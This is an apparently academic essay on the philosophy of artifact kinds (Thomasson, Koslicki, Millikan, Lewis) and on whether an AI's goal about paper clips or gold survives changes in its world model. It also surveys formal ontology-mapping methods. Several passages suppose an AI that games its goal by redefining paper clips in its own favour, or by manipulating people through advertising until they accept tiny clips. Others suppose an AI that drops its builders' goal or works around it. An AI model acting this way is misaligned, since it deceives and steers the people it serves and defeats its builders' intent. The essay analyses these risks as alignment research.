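Objects made for show are harder to account for. Someone can build a chair that he never wants anyone to sit on, or a boat that he never wants in the water, and people would still call them a chair and a boat. Thomasson concludes that members of an artifact kind need not share an intended function. Suppose a jeweller makes a gold paper clip for a museum case and never wants it to hold paper. The gold agent can add the whole object to its total, but the paper-clip agent can't use Baker's condition to explain why most people would call it a paper clip.

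Koslicki (2023) raises a different problem in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*. Every account that relies on the maker's intentions seems to make creation too easy. Suppose someone announces that a pen is now a thermometer and hangs it by the window. Koslicki holds that he has not made a thermometer, not even a bad one. Yet some artists do seem to make a new work by choosing an existing object and declaring it one. Koslicki finds no principled rule in these accounts for telling which declarations succeed. Without such a rule, anybody, including an AI that maximises paper clips, could turn a crate of nails into paper clips by declaring that they are paper clips.

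### What the maker had in mind

In *Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts* (1996), the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that people count something as a chair if they believe that someone successfully created it with the intention that it belong to the same kind as current and previous chairs. This condition doesn't mention function. Bloom was describing how people classify things, and Thomasson asked whether the same condition could also determine whether something is a chair.

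The reference of "knife" can't be fixed just by makers' intentions to make the same kind of thing as earlier knives, because the person who made the first knife could not have had that intention. Neither could people on another continent who made knives but had never seen one from anywhere else. Intending to make "one of these" isn't enough either. Bloom says that a player can turn a penny into a chess pawn by intending it to be one, but that a person who doesn't know the rules of chess can't. He also describes a madman who heaps up a little dirt and calls it a chair. In Bloom's view, the madman may not really intend to make a chair, because his idea of a chair is so far from everyone else's.

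Thomasson makes this explanation central to her account. She holds that, for any artifact kind K, x is a K only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. To have that intention, a maker must have a substantive concept of Ks and try to realise it by giving the object the features that the concept treats as relevant, which may concern function, structure, looks or history. If there were earlier makers of Ks, her concept must also largely match that of some group of them. An inventor has no earlier makers to match, but she must still be able to say more about what she is making than that it is "one of these".

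The word "largely" appears twice. One use allows for flawed artifacts. A potter who ends up with clay all over the walls hasn't made a cup, but one whose clay comes off the wheel in roughly the right form with a gap in the base has made a bad cup. Likewise, a paper clip that leaves the machine with one loop too loose is still a paper clip. The other use allows concepts to drift, so plastic hotel cards can be keys and a modern dress can be a dress, even if a Victorian dressmaker would have disagreed. For what Thomasson calls strict kinds, such as the double-breasted waistcoat or Peking duck, the maker's concept must match that of earlier makers exactly, and meeting the condition is then sufficient as well as necessary.

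Artifact kinds can drift a long way. Computers descend from adding machines by a continuous series of steps, and people no longer regard them as the same kind of thing. Knickers were originally loose breeches for men and, along one line of descent, became women's underwear. Thomasson's condition is only necessary for loose kinds, so it doesn't determine where one kind stops and the next begins. She calls that "a relatively boring issue", since people draw the line wherever it suits them. It matters more for an agent that has to count paper clips. If its total depends on whether the latest product in the series is still a paper clip, the agent can learn from this account only that the answer varies with people's interests.

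Mass production looks like another difficulty, because nobody has a separate intention for each of the million clips that come out of a factory. In a footnote, Thomasson counts everyone responsible for production as a maker, including the people who design the machinery and customers who order to a detailed description. If a machine can have the relevant intentions, an AI that runs the factory might also count as a maker. Koslicki accepts that a baker can make twelve cookies with a single intention, but she objects that nothing in the intention makes one cookie different from another, so the account can't explain what is essential to each. This is a fair objection to a theory of individual objects, but not much of a problem for a theory of kinds. An agent that wants as many clips as possible can also tell them apart by where they are.

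### What makers cannot get wrong

Thomasson concludes from her condition that, although everyone could be wrong about the nature of gold, the makers of a strict artifact kind can't be massively wrong about the features of its members. Something belongs to the kind only if it results from a largely successful attempt to realise the makers' shared concept, and the attempt is largely successful only if the object has most of the features in that concept. So every member of the kind has most of the features that its makers think relevant. In a later paper, which Koslicki quotes, Thomasson says that the inventor of a new kind isn't trying to discover what makes something a member of it, because she is deciding that herself. Koslicki compares the inventor to a parent naming a child.

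Outsiders can use "toaster" to refer to whatever is the same kind of artifact as these objects, even without a correct idea of what toasters are. Thomasson does not dispute the causal-historical theory as an account of their use. But it can't be true of everybody, because if no maker had a concept of a toaster, there would be no kind for the outsiders to refer to. A person or machine that defers about what paper clips are is ultimately deferring to other minds, whereas the chemist of 1900 could leave the nature of gold to the facts.

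The protection covers only makers, so users may be entirely wrong. For loose kinds, it weakens with distance from the maker's own time and tradition. It applies only to the features that make something a K, so makers can still be wrong about other things, such as what printing presses did to religion in Europe. Nobody can be certain of being a maker, either. In Nelson's story, people believed that they made pencils, but the real makers were aliens, whose concept was of a monitoring device. Thomasson says that no pencils exist in this story.

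Marconi objects that Thomasson gives authority to the wrong people. He argues that, on her view, the aliens' concept would determine what "pencil" refers to, so people could not call their new writing tools pencils, though plainly they would. The objection does not seem to apply to the 2003 version, in which the alien devices aren't pencils and people can use the word for the new tools. Marconi's broader suspicion, that users matter at least as much as makers, is harder to answer.

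Kornblith imagines that the person who made the first carabiner had one purpose in mind and everyone since has had another. In Koslicki's version, the inventor wanted brass knuckles for self-defence, but everyone else uses carabiners to connect ropes and harnesses. The inventor's insistence that he knows what carabiners are would not make him right. Koslicki adds the case of Alexander Graham Bell, who on one account meant his telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. If his intention determines what a telephone is, then the telephone is a hearing aid and will remain one whatever people use it for.

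Those who defend the role of makers' intentions could describe Bell's intention more generally, as an intention to build something that converts sound into electrical signals. Koslicki answers that Bell may not have intended this. Defenders could also say that the telephone has both functions, but then modern hearing aids and telephones belong to one kind, and the hearing aids are better examples of it. Or they could let users' intentions count too, but then they have no way to decide cases where users and makers disagree.

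Simon Evnine gives the most promising reply. He says that people who put an existing thing to a new use can themselves become makers. He compares this to a slur that its targets reclaim and use without contempt. If the new practice takes hold, there is a new word with the old spelling. Similarly, on his account, Bell's telephone, which was a hearing aid, is a different kind of thing from the telephone that later users created when they started talking to distant friends. This preserves the makers' authority, but it has an awkward consequence for goals. An agent told to make telephones when Bell's was the only kind would be right to keep making hearing aids long after everyone around it had begun to use the word for something else.

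### Copies of copies

Ruth Millikan and Crawford Elder appeal to the history of artifacts. On Millikan's theory, an artifact's function is whatever its ancestors did that led people to copy them. A paper clip is something people copied from earlier clips because those clips held papers together. A broken clip keeps its function, just as a diseased heart is still for pumping blood. The theory also explains why people can copy an artifact without knowing much about it.

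The hardest case for this account is the first member of any kind, which has no ancestors. The philosopher Beth Preston uses Millikan's notion in her own account of artifacts. According to Koslicki, Preston accepts that a new device has a function in virtue of what it can do if it works, and has no function if it doesn't. Koslicki asks what kind of thing a failed can-opener is if it is the first of its line. Preston rejects any appeal to the inventor's intention, and no history of use exists yet, so nothing in her account makes it a can-opener. Millikan, unlike Preston, can appeal to intention to give the prototype a function. Thomasson quotes her as saying that artifacts also have "derived" functions, which are the ones their makers intended.

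Elder holds that members of a "copied kind" share a proper function, but also a shape and a historically proper placement, roughly the surroundings in which earlier copies performed that function. Marconi notes that Elder limits this account to fairly specific kinds. It covers the Eames chair but not chairs in general. A goal about one model of steel paper clip might therefore have a target almost as well defined as gold, but a goal about paper clips in general might not, because clips of different shapes don't obviously belong to one copied kind. Clips invented separately in two countries would pose a further problem, because neither line would descend from the other.

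### Norms and new uses

Thomasson later added a social element, which Juvshik summarises in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*. Many artifacts are public, meaning that their makers intend other people to recognise them as things to treat in a certain way. A flag and a cleaning rag may be the same piece of cloth, but they differ because norms govern how people treat a flag, and scrubbing pots with it breaks them. On this account, a paper clip is something its maker intends people to recognise as subject to the norms for paper clips, which presumably include putting it on documents and keeping spare ones in a tray. Not everyone has to recognise an artifact in the intended way. For example, the makers of a mechanical shark for a film want the audience to see a shark, but don't mind if the crew sees a machine.

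It is harder to say what an artifact term refers to when a community changes the norms for using an object but not the object itself. The Pieterskerk in Leiden, a Gothic church, became an events hall through a change of ownership and some contracts, with little change to the building beyond the removal of the pews. The figure-eight is a metal device that its makers designed for lowering oneself down a rope, but climbers began using it to protect a partner as well. Some thought this unsafe because the device can put a dangerous load on the lock of a carabiner, but most climbers followed those around them, and some manufacturers began to sell it for both purposes. Marcel Scheele, who gives both examples, concludes that the figure-eight has really become a device for protecting a partner.

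Juvshik accepts these cases, and also argues that some artifacts belong to their kind through collective acceptance alone, because the maker's intention failed. He proposes that an artifact can depend on its maker's intention or on its acceptance by a social group, and that most depend on both. This is probably the most accurate description of how people behave, but it's the least helpful to an agent with a goal, because it gives no order of priority for cases where makers and the public disagree. Güngör would say that no such order exists, since there are several correct ways to sort things into artifact kinds.

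Koslicki thinks that makers, users and communities can all be wrong together. Suppose a woman invents the amulet, which she believes will protect its wearer from evil spirits. It sells well, and everyone who makes or wears one shares her belief, but there are no evil spirits. Evnine would say that these objects are amulets because the community accepts that they work. Preston would say that they have a "phantom function", since the false belief best explains why people keep making them. Koslicki replies that the whole community is under an illusion, and that the objects might really be jewellery.

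Thomasson's argument implies that any amulets that exist largely fit their makers' concept, but not that any exist. If the power to repel spirits is central to that concept, nobody has ever made an amulet. An agent could spend a century trying to make amulets and then learn, from a discovery about the world, that it had made none. Artifact terms are therefore open to the same kind of factual surprise that believers in witches faced.

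Koslicki would rather classify artifacts by their capacities, including those that a broken object would regain if someone repaired it. She admits that this has its own problem, because almost any object can be used for almost any purpose. A screwdriver, for example, can serve as a weapon. A capacity account also has to explain why a hairpin that can hold three sheets of paper together isn't a paper clip.

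### Five objects

The four main accounts agree about ordinary office paper clips but disagree about unusual cases. The most revealing case is a copy made by someone who has never seen paper and simply likes how the clip looks. Nobody intended this copy to hold anything, so it fails the test of intended function even if it could hold thirty sheets. It probably also fails Thomasson's 2003 test, unless the concept of a paper clip is mostly about shape and material. It probably passes on the copying account, because there were clips for her to copy only because earlier ones held paper together. One could object that this function played no part in her reasons for making the copy.

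If a passing lorry accidentally bends a wire into a double loop, the wire has the right shape and would work as a clip, but all four accounts exclude it. An agent that identified clips with a camera would count it as one. The entries in the table below follow from applying each condition to the object. Where the answer depends on a further fact, the table gives that fact.

| Object | Intended function | Maker's successful intention | History of copying | Public norms |
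|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary clip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A broken clip | Yes | Yes, if it largely came out as its maker intended | Yes | Yes, if its maker meant people to treat it as a clip |
| A wire bent into the shape by accident | No | No | No | No, though someone could later adopt it as a clip |
| A plastic clip | Yes | Yes, if its maker's concept largely matches that of earlier makers | Yes on Millikan's version; on Elder's, only if the shape is close enough | Yes, if its maker meant people to treat it as a clip |
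| A copy by someone who does not know its use | No | Probably not | Probably yes | No, unless acceptance by other people is enough |

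## The argument that goals about artifacts are more fragile

People often lose a whole picture of the world and carry on with their lives. In his 2016 essay on the orthogonality thesis, Gillis explains this by arguing that a human brain doesn't apply one utility function all the time. The same person thinks over a disturbing discovery with different wishes in the morning than when tired and hungry, and also imagines how others would take the news. Some of these partial selves cope better than others, and their responses then merge, so the person comes through with slightly different values.

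Gillis argues that if this is the only way through an ontological crisis, the values of any mind capable of science will change. An AI that rapidly improved itself would have to do pioneering science, such as working out how proteins fold or modelling human minds. It would therefore have to be open to "value drift" and could not keep a fixed goal of filling the universe with paper clips. An AI that did keep that goal could not do the science, so people would probably recognise the danger in time and destroy it. He admits that this offers little comfort, because an AI that drifts away from paper clips may adopt a goal that is just as dangerous.

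The argument depends almost entirely on the "if". Gillis describes one kind of mind that survives ontological crises, but he does not show that no other kind could. An agent with a reliable rule for rebinding its goal would be a counterexample. His protein example is also weaker since 2020, when DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold has no goals in the outside world that could drift. A new fundamental physics would have been a better example. Even then, an agent open to drift might drift very little, or it might change some of its values and still want paper clips.

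His argument also applies to every fixed goal. If it works, the gold agent is in as much trouble as the paper-clip agent.

### A version that separates gold from paper clips

The theories of reference suggest a narrower argument, on which goals about artifacts are in special danger. Gillis did not make this argument. It is a reconstruction that combines his claim about learning with the philosophy of natural-kind terms and artifact terms:

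1. An agent that becomes highly capable by learning will revise its ontology.
2. A natural-kind term keeps its reference through these revisions, because it refers to whatever shares the nature of the original samples.
3. What an artifact term refers to depends on functions and intentions, which do not appear in fundamental physics.
4. So, after a deep enough revision, a goal about artifacts no longer has a determinate target.
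5. When a goal has several possible targets, the most natural one wins, and the agent ends up pursuing a natural kind.

On this argument, the gold agent would keep making gold, while the paper-clip agent's goal would shift towards something like iron. The orthogonality thesis would then fail for a large class of goals, at least for agents that become intelligent by learning.

The physicist Tegmark (2014) had already defended a similar view in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines an AI whose builders want it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then learns enough about humans to conclude that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal people state in terms of their present understanding. He says the only goals people can currently program that are sure to stay well defined are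 those about physical quantities alone, such as energy, entropy and arrangements of particles. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats this "physics challenge" as one of four possible weaknesses in a theory of AI goals, one of whose two cornerstones is the orthogonality thesis.

Tegmark's example is the soul, which was supposed to be part of nature, not an artifact, and the goal failed because "soul" referred to nothing. His confidence in physical quantities also seems too strong. Newton's "mass" was a physical quantity, and relativity left it with two candidate referents. A goal about a physical quantity is safe only if the physics behind it is final, and Tegmark says that nobody fully knows the laws of physics yet. His list of quantities that look definable includes the fraction of the universe's matter in the form of a particular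 organism, such as human beings or the bacterium *E. coli*. If particle physics can pick out a bacterium, it can presumably pick out a bent steel wire, which is much simpler. But a description of the wire alone would leave out whether somebody made it to hold papers.

### What happens to a paper clip when the physics changes

Capable agents will very likely revise their ontologies because, as Tegmark points out, a better model of the world helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has. Builders can't avoid the problem by giving the agent the correct physics at the start, because they don't know it.

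However, an agent can revise its ontology without discarding the old objects. An engineer who understands quantum mechanics still designs paper clips with ordinary mechanics, which predicts how steel wire bends and springs back. An agent could likewise keep a model of desks and wires alongside its new physics and continue to use that model for its goal. The argument works only if the change is more drastic, as in Dai's story, where the robot's new model contains no coins for its utility function to count.

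Pärnpuu's classification helps show which changes threaten which goals. In what he calls a change of granularity, an agent describes the same environment in larger or smaller pieces. In a change of context, the level of detail stays the same, but the agent's surroundings or the society around it change.

An agent can deal with some changes of detail fairly easily, because a "bridge law" links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one. For example, one such law explains the temperature of a gas by the average energy of its moving molecules. An agent that has to keep a tank of gas at a certain temperature can use this law to restate its goal in terms of molecules. The gold agent could use "Gold is the element with 79 protons" in the same way.

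The worst cases involve what the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called incommensurability. He held that when one universal theory replaces another, their concepts may have no logical relation, even if both theories account for the same observations. Pärnpuu applies this to the move from Newton to Einstein. He thinks that neither a bridge law nor more data would be enough in that case, and that the agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

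Between these extremes is multiple realizability, where one higher-level category corresponds to many lower-level categories. Pain is the standard example. A human and a chimpanzee may both be in pain even if their brains are in different physical states. Similarly, two people can both have blue eyes because of different combinations of genes, so no law can equate having blue eyes with having a particular gene.

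Paper clips are multiply realizable too, since they can be made of steel, brass or plastic. This is the best reply to the claim that new physics would leave artifact terms with nothing to refer to. Functions don't appear in fundamental physics, but things that perform them still exist. Whatever steel turns out to consist of, a looped wire will still hold three sheets of paper together, because any acceptable physics has to be consistent with that observation. By contrast, the discovery of neutrons raised a new question about which atoms an agent that wants gold should want. The argument therefore seems to get the comparison backwards when physics changes only in detail, because a discovery about matter can split "gold" into several possible meanings without affecting the meaning of "paper clip".

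Pärnpuu regards multiple realizability as an obstacle, though, because the agent can't rely on a single bridge law. If the paper-clip agent had only a model of particles, it would need either an endless list of arrangements or a way to recognise what they have in common. "Paper clip" would still refer to paper clips, but the agent might not be able to find them. He suggests that observation can often help, since anyone can see that two people have blue eyes without knowing their genes. Similarly, the paper-clip agent can test a clip by putting it on some paper and shaking it. He warns that judging pain by behaviour can mislead an agent.

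Shaking some paper tests only what an object can do, and a hairpin might pass. If being a paper clip also depends on what the maker intended, the agent needs a model of the maker's mind, and the science most likely to disturb its goal is psychology. Eliminative materialists think a finished science of the brain will show that beliefs and intentions do not exist. If they are right, and nothing is a paper clip unless someone intended it to be one, then "paper clip" refers to nothing, just as "witch" does. It seems more likely that brain science will explain what intentions are, much as chemistry explained what water is, in which case "paper clip" would still refer to something.

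### Changes in what surrounds the agent

A change of context can undermine a goal even when none of its terms has split or failed. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that tries to improve a local economy by building houses and driving people to work. The agent then learns astronomy. If it starts to measure its actions against the whole universe, driving one person to work no longer seems worth doing, although "house" and "work" still apply to the same things.

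He suggests that such an agent could run simulations with both the old and the new model, and keep whichever makes it more successful at its original goal. This works for another of his examples, a program that handles text as strings of letters and then discovers punctuation, because punctuation makes its writing more like human writing. But it would be a bad rule for the paper-clip agent, because learning about iron in asteroids would make the agent far more successful. Following the rule would lead it to extend its work to the asteroids, even if its builders only wanted to supply one office.

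Changes in social context affect what people apply a term to. An agent that looks after people's health, and defines a human being as an organism with certain DNA and body parts, might harm a patient who has replaced much of his body with machinery. As long as there are people to watch, an agent can guard against this mistake by observing how they talk and behave. Such observation would be little help with undiscovered physics, though Pärnpuu admits in a footnote that an agent could learn a lot of known nuclear physics by listening to physicists and looking at the machines they build.

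In an office, the paper-clip agent has the advantage that it can ask people whether the new magnetic strips count as paper clips, but it also depends on them. If everyone disappeared, the gold agent could still examine the metal in its drawer, while the paper-clip agent would have only records of what people used to say and do. Following people closely is also risky. Pärnpuu notes that in wartime people give less weight to the lives of innocent civilians, and that a very powerful agent that copied this change could do far more harm than they do.

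### Doubtful cases that need no new physics

New physics may not change whether ordinary paper clips count as paper clips, but the goal of making them can still lack a determinate target if there are enough unusual cases. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count, or clips in a computer simulation, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when used. He also asks about clips only 20 nanometres long, and about ordinary clips in a world where the agent has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips. Giving the agent a sample and telling it to make more things "like this" would not settle these questions. It would raise another form of the qua problem, because a thing can be like the sample in its history or even in the dust on its surface.

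These examples support the claim that a goal about paper clips is indeterminate, but they count against the argument's explanation for the indeterminacy. The builders of 1900 could have asked every question except the one about computers without changing their ontology. Science mainly adds the power to produce doubtful cases easily. Nobody in 1900 could make a clip 20 nanometres long, so it didn't matter whether one would count. An agent with much better tools might be able to make enormous numbers of them.

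One possible response is to let the agent hedge. Petersen discusses a design by Daniel Dewey in which an agent considers many possible utility functions, weights each by how likely it is to be right, and maximises the weighted average. Suppose the paper-clip agent gives 90 per cent weight to the view that a paper clip must be able to hold ordinary paper, and 10 per cent to the view that only its shape matters. With the same steel it can make either a thousand usable clips or a billion clips too tiny to hold paper. The usable clips are paper clips on both views, so they score 1,000. The tiny ones are paper clips on only the second view, so they score 10 per cent of a billion, or 100 million. The agent would make the tiny clips, even though it thinks they probably aren't paper clips.

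The agent could instead rescale the two views so that the best achievable result on each counts as 1. The usable clips would then score about 0.9 and the tiny ones 0.1, which reverses the decision. But the meaning of "paper clip" doesn't determine which scale to use, so the agent's builders would have to choose. Where the term is indeterminate, there is also no fact about which view is right, so the weights can't express how likely each view is to be right.

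Petersen thinks that an intelligent agent would do better than this. It would have to learn the details of its goal by looking for a coherent combination of beliefs and desires. It already plans for future versions of itself to carry on its purposes, and would realise that its designers have roughly the same relation to it as it has to those versions. It could work out why they wanted paper clips and what they would not have wanted, and so would make useful ones. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical for such reasons.

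If he is right, a vague goal about artifacts would move towards human purposes rather than towards iron. The weakest step in the argument is from future selves to designers. As Bostrom argues, an agent has a reason to care about its future self's goals because that self will help decide whether its present goals succeed. This reason does not apply to its designers, who have already acted. The agent could understand exactly why they wanted paper clips without caring.

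Petersen allows for an exception, since builders might be able to specify a paper clip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, each within a certain tolerance. The agent would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says people would still be in serious trouble. Such a goal would probably be about as stable as one about gold, but it would be about steel loops, which count whether or not they could hold paper. Much of the worry about paper-clip maximisers therefore remains, because builders could get a stable and dangerous goal very close to the original by giving up the artifact term.

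### Do natural kinds attract goals?

The argument also assumes that an agent with several possible targets will pursue the most natural one. The best-known support for this is Lewis's view, called reference magnetism, that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates.

Lewis defended the view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) as an answer to Putnam. Putnam had argued that if the only requirement on what people's words refer to is that their best theory of the world comes out true, there are countless ways to satisfy it. If the world has enough things in it, someone could assign strange referents to "gold", "heavy" and every other word while keeping every sentence of the theory true. Adding that "gold" must refer to whatever causes people to use the word doesn't help, because that is just another sentence whose words need referents.

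Lewis thought it obvious that words have fairly definite referents, so he concluded that something else must narrow the choice. He proposed that some things are more eligible as referents than others. He compared a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much more eligible because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at his edges, and he is at the centre of many causes and effects.

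But by the same standard, a paper clip is a fairly good candidate. It has a clear edge where the steel meets the air. Being a paper clip is a less natural property than being iron, but Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree and balances it against how well a referent fits what people believe. People believe that some paper clips are plastic and that frying pans aren't paper clips. Iron fits these beliefs so badly that his theory gives no reason to think "paper clip" could come to refer to it.

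Chalmers thinks the preference for natural kinds comes from speakers, and he notes that it varies from word to word. If naturalness constrained "weight" as strongly as it constrains "mass", then "weight" would presumably refer to mass too. He also imagines someone who stipulates that "glubs" are octagonal tables. He thinks it would be bizarre for a theory to imply that the word might refer to something more natural despite the stipulation. But he allows that naturalness might break ties, or settle cases where speakers have no disposition to answer either way.

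The argument can reasonably support only that smaller role. If several readings of "paper clip" fit past use equally well, the correct one might be whichever is easiest to define in physical terms, probably one about shape and material, like Petersen's exact specification. The paper-clip agent's goal would then drift from clips that hold paper to steel loops that needn't hold anything. That would be a real loss to its builders, but it would not turn the goal into one about a natural kind.

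A more serious difficulty is that reference magnetism constrains interpreters. It is a theory about which interpretation of a language is correct, and Lewis insists that speakers' intentions do not establish the constraint, so it need not play any part in an agent's decisions. Lewis did not limit the role of natural properties to words, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* includes mental content among the subjects for which he relied on them. But even if the correct interpretation of the paper-clip agent is that it wants steel loops, this fact does not cause it to pursue them. Its next action depends on its program and its inputs, and someone who could predict its every movement from particle physics would not need to know what it was referring to.

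Naturalness could affect what an agent does if the agent learned its goal from examples and preferred simple ways of classifying them. But this effect would come from how the agent learned. The classification it found simplest would also depend on the concepts it already had, which might be quite unlike the basic terms of physics.

### Reference and motivation

The same gap between reference and behaviour weakens the claim that gold goals are safe because "gold" keeps its reference. The two agents described earlier have identical programs, but one has gold in its sample drawer and the other has a metal that passes all the same tests. If Putnam is right, their words refer to different metals. They will still act identically as long as their instruments give the same readings. A better instrument that distinguishes the metals may lead them to act differently, but only because their programs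 respond to the different readings.

The gold agent will therefore keep pursuing gold through a change of theory only if it is disposed to defer to the facts about what gold is. Without that disposition, it could collect pyrite even though its builders' word "gold" refers stably to the metal.

Philosophers who agree about this can still disagree about what such an agent's goal is. June Ku, who has developed a formal theory of how to work out an ethical goal for AI, takes a "neo-descriptivist" view. She relies on intensions. An intension is roughly a function that gives a term's referent for each way the world could be. The intension does not depend on the agent's environment, though the referent does. Ku thinks that the simplest systems with goals refer only to their own sensory states. A system refers to things outside itself if, given how it reasons, "the cause of these sensations" describes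 the content of its thoughts better than "these sensations" does.

On a causal view, an agent's connections to the world play a more direct part in determining what it aims at. Suppose a metal strip closes a switch whenever it gets cold. If the switch controls a heater, the device keeps a room warm, but if it controls an air conditioner, the device makes a cold room colder. Nobody could tell which of these the device does by examining only the strip, so it seems that what a system aims at depends partly on what it is connected to. But Ku could say that something so simple has no goal about the room at all, which makes the example less decisive.

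The argument about artifacts relies on ideas from both sides of this dispute. Its contrast between gold and paper clips comes from the causal view, on which samples can determine what "gold" refers to even if nobody can describe gold. But any conclusion about what the agents will do has to rest on their dispositions, which is closer to Ku's approach. Much of the contrast then disappears, because builders who can make one agent defer to samples of gold may be able to make another defer to people about paper clips. Either agent will have trouble if its rule doesn't settle a case, such as a tiny clip or a radioactive form of gold.

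Tegmark gives a separate reason, which does not depend on reference, for expecting intelligent agents to abandon their goals. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but people who understand this use contraceptives anyway. An AI that came to understand itself might likewise find the goal its builders gave it banal and look for ways around it.

Tegmark's comparison with human evolution supports less than he suggests. As he says, people are loyal only to the emotional preferences that evolution gave them. They never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they did not give it up when they learned about evolution. The closest parallel is an AI whose builders wanted paper clips but whose training gave it a liking for shiny double loops. It might make excellent paper clips until it became clever enough to make shinier loops that could not hold paper. Its goal would not have changed,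 and no word would have lost its reference. Builders who worry only about ontological shifts could easily miss this failure.

### When the agent is the maker

If a machine can have intentions, an AI that runs a paper-clip factory is a maker of paper clips on Thomasson's account. Its own idea of a paper clip then helps to determine what counts towards its goal, as long as that idea largely matches the one that some group of earlier makers had. This difficulty has no obvious counterpart for goals about gold.

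Suppose the agent changes its design slightly with every batch, always in a way that saves steel. Each new design largely matches the previous one, which came from the agent's own factories. If every design keeps nine tenths of the features of its predecessor, and lost features never return, only about 35 per cent of the original features remain after ten changes. Thomasson's condition is only a necessary one for loose kinds, so she need not accept that the last product is a paper clip, but her condition alone would not rule it out. Koslicki worries that some accounts let makers create artifacts merely by declaring them. That worry is even more pressing here, because the agent wants the largest possible total of paper clips.

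Whether the agent would take advantage of this depends on how its goal works. If it judges every future product by its present idea of a paper clip, it has no reason to loosen that idea, because products that fit only the looser idea would not count. This applies Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their goals. But if its goal is to make whatever the makers of paper clips count as paper clips, it can raise its total by changing its own mind, since it is itself a maker. A disposition to defer protected the gold agent, but it would not protect this agent, which would be deferring to itself.

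The gold agent cannot do the same thing, because intending lead to be gold does not make it gold. If its goal counted as gold whatever chemists call "gold", it might try to persuade them to use the word more broadly. If its goal were to make more of whatever is currently in the drawer, it could replace the gold with something cheaper. Builders can prevent both by tying the goal to the nature the original samples had before the agent could interfere with them. They lose very little by doing this, since later samples of gold will have the same nature.

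Builders could also tie "paper clip" to what human makers meant by it on a certain date. The agent could then no longer rewrite its own goal, but it also wouldn't follow people if they changed their minds about what a paper clip is. If the builders instead tied the term to what present-day users mean by it, the agent would have a reason to influence those users, perhaps by advertising tiny clips until people accepted them. Builders can give the agent a goal about gold that it cannot manipulate and that still allows for later discoveries, but to protect a goal about paper clips in the same way, they have to make it less responsive to people.

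## Formal models of agents whose ontology changes

Builders who want an agent to defer to samples or to people still have to write a program that will do this after the agent's model of the world changes. Researchers have tried to specify mathematically what such a program must do. The earliest attempt used a world with only four or five states. Work from 2025 addresses the more general question of when one agent can express another's concepts in its own terms.

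### A map between two models

De Blanc's method applies to what he calls finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function U over the states of the old model.

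When the agent adopts a new model, it needs a map φ that, for each new state, assigns a probability to every old state. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc looks for the map φ under which each model best simulates the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent could translate its present state into the old model, work out the result there, and translate that result back. Translating back requires another map, here called ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) A good pair of maps makes these indirect predictions accurate in both directions and also gives the right sensor readings.

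He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is zero if the distribution Q matches the distribution P and grows as Q becomes a worse substitute for it. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sum in brackets covers the actions, and the last two terms cover the sensor readings. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would give tables of the wrong size. The version here follows his prose.)

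He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

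| Old location | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to location 4 and 0 to the others. In the new model, it gives 1 to location 5 and 0 to the others, so the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

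The example is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If its goal had been to stand at old location 2, the new utilities would be 1 for location 2 and about 0.5 for the middle of the corridor. These values are definite, though most people would have no firm opinion about what they should be. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the ends, but a round trip from the new middle location returns there with a probability of only 0.276.

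He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large ontologies. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions. For gold, a more important limitation is that the method preserves only the distinctions the old model already drew. Suppose the old model has a single state in which the drawer holds yellow metal, and the new model has one state for a drawer of gold and another for a drawer of pyrite. Both new states probably resemble the old one more than they resemble any alternative, such as an empty drawer. If so, φ maps both to the old state and the pyrite gets full utility. To prevent this, the builders would have to include in the old model a distinction between metal that shares the samples' nature and metal that only passes the tests.

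The method also has no way to indicate that a term has failed to refer. The probabilities for each new state have to add up to one, so every new state must correspond to some mixture of old ones. An agent whose old model contained ghosts would still get a utility for every state of a world without them. The agent might notice that even the best maps left a large error, but de Blanc gives no threshold at which it should reject them.

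### Why an agent might want only fundamental carbon

Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has the opposite problem, because it never adopts a new model. In the Arbital entry, he asks how someone with unlimited computing power could program an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. But the builders may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how the agent's model represents them.

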